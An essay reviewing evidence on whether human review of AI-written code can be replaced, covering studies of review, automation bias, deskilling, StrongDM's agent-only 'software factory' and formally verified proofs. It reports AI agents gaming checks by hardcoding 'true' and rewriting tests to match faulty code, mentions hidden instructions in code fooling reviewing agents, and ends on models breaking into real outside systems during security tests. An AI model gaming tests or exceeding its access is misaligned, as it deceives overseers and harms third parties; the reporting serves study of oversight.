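People can also act against their own opinions. Martin, for example, has stopped reading code even though he thinks it unsafe to stop. An experiment that measured only opinions would have counted him as a supporter of review. Another programmer might believe that review is obsolete but keep doing it because a customer's contract requires it. Researchers therefore have to observe software teams to learn what they do.

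A company could test the effect of the claim on practice fairly easily. It could show half of its programmers a short message saying that human review will inevitably disappear, and show the other half a message of the same length on another subject. It would then record who opened and read the next AI-written change before approving it. Suppose that half of the programmers normally read the change, and that the message lowers this by five percentage points, about the size of the effects that Battiston and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about this many programmers in each group:

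2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Only a large company could do this alone, but several smaller ones could pool their results. They should use changes that a specialist has already checked, so that no customers are harmed if the message works.

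## Human review of AI output: what it catches and what replaces it

Having programmers read AI-written changes before approving them matters mainly if reading catches faults that nothing else would. Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in June in *The End of Code Review* that it no longer does. The paper claims that coding agents can now meet every goal of code review at a lower cost than people can.

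### The case for letting agents review

Monperrus takes four goals of review from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how its code is changing. Agents can pursue the first two by reading the whole project as well as the changed lines, running the tests, and fixing the problems they find. For the other two, they can write an explanation of every change. Human review takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large companies, and code authors often wait more than a day for comments.

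Monperrus also criticizes the arrangement most companies tried first, where an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. The reviewer sees hundreds of plausible lines and a row of passed tests, finds real scrutiny exhausting, and gives what Monperrus calls a rubber stamp. He adds that reviewers can't keep up with the volume, and a rough calculation supports him. Osmani reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If review previously took 10–15% of working time, reading eight times as much code with the same care would take 80–120%. The two figures come from different companies, but even half that workload would fill about half the week.

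Monperrus acknowledges that he presents no new experiment. His evidence is mostly about what agents can do. On SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from open-source projects, the share that AI systems solved rose from about 1.7% to more than 70% in roughly two years. But fixing a known problem is different from noticing an unknown one in someone else's work. For the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp AI-written code, he cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft, published years before coding agents existed. It can show that human reviewers were already poor at finding deep faults, but not that they read AI-written code less carefully.

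He addresses several objections. A reviewing agent may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, so he would use several different models and require them to agree. Someone could hide instructions in the code to fool a reviewing agent, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. His proposal is milder than his title, because he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code.

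Monperrus makes an inevitability analogy in parts of the paper. He likens agent review to compilation, a step that runs, reports and either passes or blocks the change, and says the only open question is how quickly the shift will spread. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, although an agent can comment differently on the same change each time it runs.

### What reviewers do besides finding faults

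The engineer John Allspaw replied in August with *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026), where he calls this kind of reasoning the substitution myth. Someone divides a person's work into functions, shows that a machine can perform each one, and declares the person redundant. Allspaw thinks the most valuable part of the work is often the way a person combines the functions, which a list of functions leaves out.

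When an experienced engineer doesn't understand a change, that is itself a finding, because the code may be too complicated or its purpose unclear. A reviewer may also ask whether the change is needed at all, or point out that it treats a symptom. Reviewers know things that nobody wrote down in the project, such as a recent failure in the same service or a request from the lawyers to stop recording certain data. People also examine a change more carefully when they will be held responsible for it. Allspaw therefore describes review as a way to coordinate people and govern what gets built, as well as to detect faults.

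Armin Ronacher, another programmer, made a similar point in July, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes. Before AI agents, anyone who wanted to change a colleague's code usually had to read it and ask questions, which was slow. Ronacher admits that much of the delay was waste, but says some of it helped the two people find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

Allspaw has no measurements either, and some of his examples are better than others. A company could give its reviewing agent the incident reports and the lawyers' request, and tell it to question whether each change is needed, but it would have more trouble passing on an unrecorded, informal agreement. A reviewer's confusion matters a great deal if people will have to repair the code, and less if only agents will ever touch it. He also argues for involving a person somewhere, which doesn't have to mean reading every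 line. A team could discuss whether it needs a change before the agent writes it.

In 2013, Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% were about defects, as Osmani recounts. Monperrus uses this research to argue that people are unreliable at finding faults, but Allspaw could use it to argue that they were busy with something else. The count doesn't settle the disagreement, because one comment that stops a serious fault may be more valuable than fifty about naming.

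### Which bugs people and agents catch

A better test would give people and agents the same faults to find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) came close. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes became part of the product and missed the other half, which were found later. The team then gave each change to AI reviewers without saying that it contained a bug, and counted how often the bug appeared among an agent's five most serious comments.

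| Bugs | Human reviewers | Best agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by people before the change went in | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
| Found only afterwards | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Average | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

The scores in the human column depend on how the researchers chose the bugs. If they had chosen only bugs that reviewers caught, people would have scored 100%. The benchmark therefore can't measure how good human reviewers are, and the 22-point gap in the bottom row doesn't show that agents are better than people at finding bugs.

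The best agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had slipped past human reviewers, which is a strong argument for adding it. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so a team that dropped human review would lose those. In the earlier invented example, where a human review saved $75 on average, adding this agent would reduce the review's value to about $15, less than its $60 cost. The review would still be worth its cost if the bugs were dangerous enough or the agent missed enough of them.

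Agents are likely to miss more in large private projects. On 800 further changes from two repositories at one company, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and agents are much better at finding visible bugs. They also did worse on large changes and were sometimes misled by inaccurate descriptions of a change. Human reviewers were relatively better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, which fits Allspaw's account. They were relatively worse at finding severe bugs, which doesn't support relying on people where the stakes are highest.

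These figures will soon be out of date. The best model in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and by July a newer one caught 71.9%. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found and doesn't measure the time developers would waste on false alarms.

Anthropic's own experience suggests a lower figure for the faults that matter most. The company runs an automated reviewer on nearly every change, and according to Osmani its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But when Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, it estimated that such a reviewer would have caught only about a third of them. Bugs that cause incidents may be harder to see, since careful people have usually missed them.

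### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

A person given an AI's advice may do worse than the better of the two would alone. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found didn't increase, and they saved no time. The model's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned.

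Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make human review fail even when it still appears to be happening. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors' decisions with known answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. People also defer more when the output is harder to verify, and showing them the machine's reasons doesn't reliably help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians were also swayed by a modern language model, even when it was wrong.

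Doctors have also made the opposite mistake. In a 2024 trial, which used AI that is now outdated, researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, while those with only their usual resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model evidently failed to use much of what it got right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites newer work suggesting that doctors may gain more from AI if they receive training in using it.

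Researchers don't always find automation bias when they look for it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients. If physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of physicians without the chatbot, but a classifier trained to distinguish them did little better than guessing. This is some evidence against copying, although copying would leave no trace in the notes if the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians.

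These medical results don't show how often a software company's own reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. The company could measure this by adding known faults to some changes in a sandbox and counting how many the reviewers report. The approval rate alone isn't enough, because reviewers who approve nearly everything may be rubber-stamping or may be reviewing good code.

### Skill after the machine has gone

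Human checks are also a fallback for when AI fails, but people may lose the skill they need if they rarely practise without AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

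Among patients examined without AI, they had found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients beforehand and found one in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may not have changed as much as this suggests. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that adjusting for known differences doesn't account for unmeasured ones. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a trend over time might explain part of the drop.

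A Norwegian trial found no such loss (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
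| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, so the Norwegian result is evidence against an equally large loss.

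Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect of using AI might fade once a doctor works without it all the time. The studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian one excluded the smallest growths. If timing does explain the difference, a person who works with AI most days could be a poor fallback when it first fails but recover with practice. A company that wants its reviewers as a fallback could have them review some changes without AI comments and record what they miss.

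### How developers check at present

Most evidence about everyday practice comes from watching or interviewing small groups. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Each developer worked with a coding agent for 45 minutes on a task they chose, while thinking aloud. Nine reviewed every change the agent made. Three didn't necessarily read the code, but watched what the agent decided and what the program did. The last mostly wrote the code himself.

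All nine developers who read everything were working within their expertise, and the three who didn't were working outside it. Reading unfamiliar code is slow and less rewarding, so they understandably read less of it, but this means people may check least where they would be slowest to notice a mistake in the running program. With so few people, the pattern could be a coincidence. The developers also knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful. The agents of late 2025 were another reason for them to be careful.

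By June 2026, developers had found ways to save effort when checking agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes how they limited what the agent could do and planned the work with it before any code existed, then watched it run and reviewed the result. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but passed tests are much weaker evidence if the agent wrote them.

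Larger datasets give mixed support to the idea that human review is a rubber stamp. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, though someone may have read them without commenting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' changes faster than human ones, but that changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion when they reviewed AI-written code. Many AI-written changes seem to get no human review, but reviewers give the rest at least as much attention as human-written code, so an average over all changes would hide the difference.

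Even the companies that make AI coding tools report that human review is under strain. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that its engineers' code output tripled in a year and that many changes were skimmed instead of read carefully.

### StrongDM's factory

A few teams have banned human review. The best-documented is a three-person team at StrongDM, which started in July 2025. Its two main rules are that people must not write the code and must not review it (McCarthy 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Willison visited the team that October and was surprised that its software managed users' permissions across connected services, because a mistake there can let the wrong person in (2026, *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*).

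The process, which McCarthy calls a software factory, works roughly like this:

1. The team supplies a specification and a set of scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do from start to finish. An invented example is a new employee who needs a shared folder and must lose access to it on leaving.
2. Agents write the code from the specification.
3. The software runs through the scenarios in a simulated world. The team has built imitations of the services it connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive.
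4. A language model judges the results. The score, called satisfaction, is the share of all the runs that would probably satisfy the user.
5. The agents revise the code and repeat the process until the results are good enough.

The team introduced the scenarios because the agents cheated. Early on, an agent that had to pass a narrow test would write code that returned "true", and it could also rewrite a test to match its faulty code. The team therefore often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. This addresses the problem that an agent's errors can collect where the checks are weakest.

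The simulated services let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real system. Jay Taylor, who created the simulations, had agents build them from each service's public documentation. He also required each simulation to work with the popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. That is a sensible independent check, though a simulation can still lack odd behaviour that neither the documentation nor the libraries reveal.

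A satisfaction score is less reassuring for security software. If 970 of 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, the score is 97%, but that doesn't show whether the other 30 runs had an ugly menu or gave a stranger access to the payroll. The judge is a language model, like the agent that wrote the code, so it may overlook the same things. A person could examine the failed runs without reading any code, and would learn more from them than from the score.

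McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. At that price, the substitute checks may cost more than a human reviewer would, although the factory could also produce far more software. McCarthy's account shows that a small team can build working software this way, but he gives no figures for defects or security incidents.

### A named owner for every change

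Osmani held in September 2026 that every change needs some review and an owner, a position between StrongDM's and the older habit of reading every line. The owner decides how closely to look, depending on how sensitive the code is and how good the automated checks are. He expects companies to give up line-by-line reading at different speeds, depending on how much effort it takes to check work that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss.

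Osmani helps build a tool that writes code, and he admits he isn't neutral. The two costs he describes are still useful because other people can estimate them.

In October Osmani and two colleagues described how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviews its own work. As Willison quotes them, they regard "did a human read the code?" as a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Claude reviews and repairs most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. According to Osmani, Anthropic's automated reviewer raised the share of changes that receive substantial comments from 16% to 54%, but it can't approve changes, which a person still has to do.

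Ownership works only if the owner can reject changes. An engineer who must approve forty changes in a morning, and whose manager counts the approvals, owns them in name only. If Monperrus is right about rubber stamps, they would appear under these conditions, so a company that adopts Osmani's arrangement should check how often its owners send changes back and whether those decisions were right.

### What happens to AI-written code afterwards

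Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed code changes by AI agents and humans that went into popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a fix that the researchers could confirm, compared with 2.34% of the human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

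The difference is worth worrying about, but it amounts to only about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 changes. Agents opened most of the fixes to their own work. When a fix takes an agent ten minutes, a project may repair small faults that it would have left alone in human code, which could explain some of the gap. The agents in the study are also more than a year old.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects until May 2026. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 2.7% of the lines written by people. An automated scanner also found 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line in the agents' code. Overall, though, people and agents changed both kinds of code at similar rates, and they made fewer style changes to the agents' code.

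Their study also comes closest to measuring what happens without review. Projects that accepted more changes without review had to change their AI-written code more, relative to their human-written code. Each rise of ten percentage points in the share of unreviewed changes went with a rise of about 6% in this relative amount of later change. This is limited evidence that reading code helps, because the 6% covers every kind of later change, including improvements, and the confidence interval only just excludes no relationship. A project in a hurry might also skip both review and testing, in which case more reading alone wouldn't help much.

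*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that projects had already accepted and found that acceptance was not a reliable sign of good code. That counts against relying on the approval step as it was, but the fault might have been with human reviewers, automated checks, or both. To find out what human reading adds, researchers would have to randomly assign similar AI-written changes to be read or left unread, then count the serious faults in each group. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of reviewers' automation bias and fatigue.

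### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians have found a way to trust AI output that no person has read. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

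Nobody had to, because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if even one doesn't. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and they can write separate checkers to compare with it. The author's skill and motives don't affect the check, so the kernel would have rejected the proof if Claude had taken a shortcut. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

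People still had to check that Claude had proved the right statement. The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that wherever this function equals zero, apart from at s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is 1/2. If a faulty definition had meant that no number counted as a zero, the statement would have been trivially true, and the kernel would have accepted a worthless proof of it. Checkers also have to make sure that the proof makes no extra assumptions. But the statement takes only a few lines, so people can check it far more carefully than they could check 17 million lines.

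This is a much better precedent than the elevator for leaving AI output unread, because an AI produced the output and the reason for trusting it is clear. But it depends on an exact specification, which requests to coding agents rarely include.

Programmers can state some properties of ordinary software exactly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

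For a library used with one family of computer chips, the results show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't prove that the software is correct, because they don't show whether the library does what its users want or what happens with larger inputs. But a human reader could never check every input the proof covers. A team could let machines check the properties it can state exactly and save its reviewers for the rest.

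A proof about finished software also can't cover what an agent does while it is working. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. A compiler can't fail this way because it has no task beyond translation. Reading an agent's code afterwards would be too late to prevent a break-in, so people also need to limit what the agent can access and be able to stop it while it runs.
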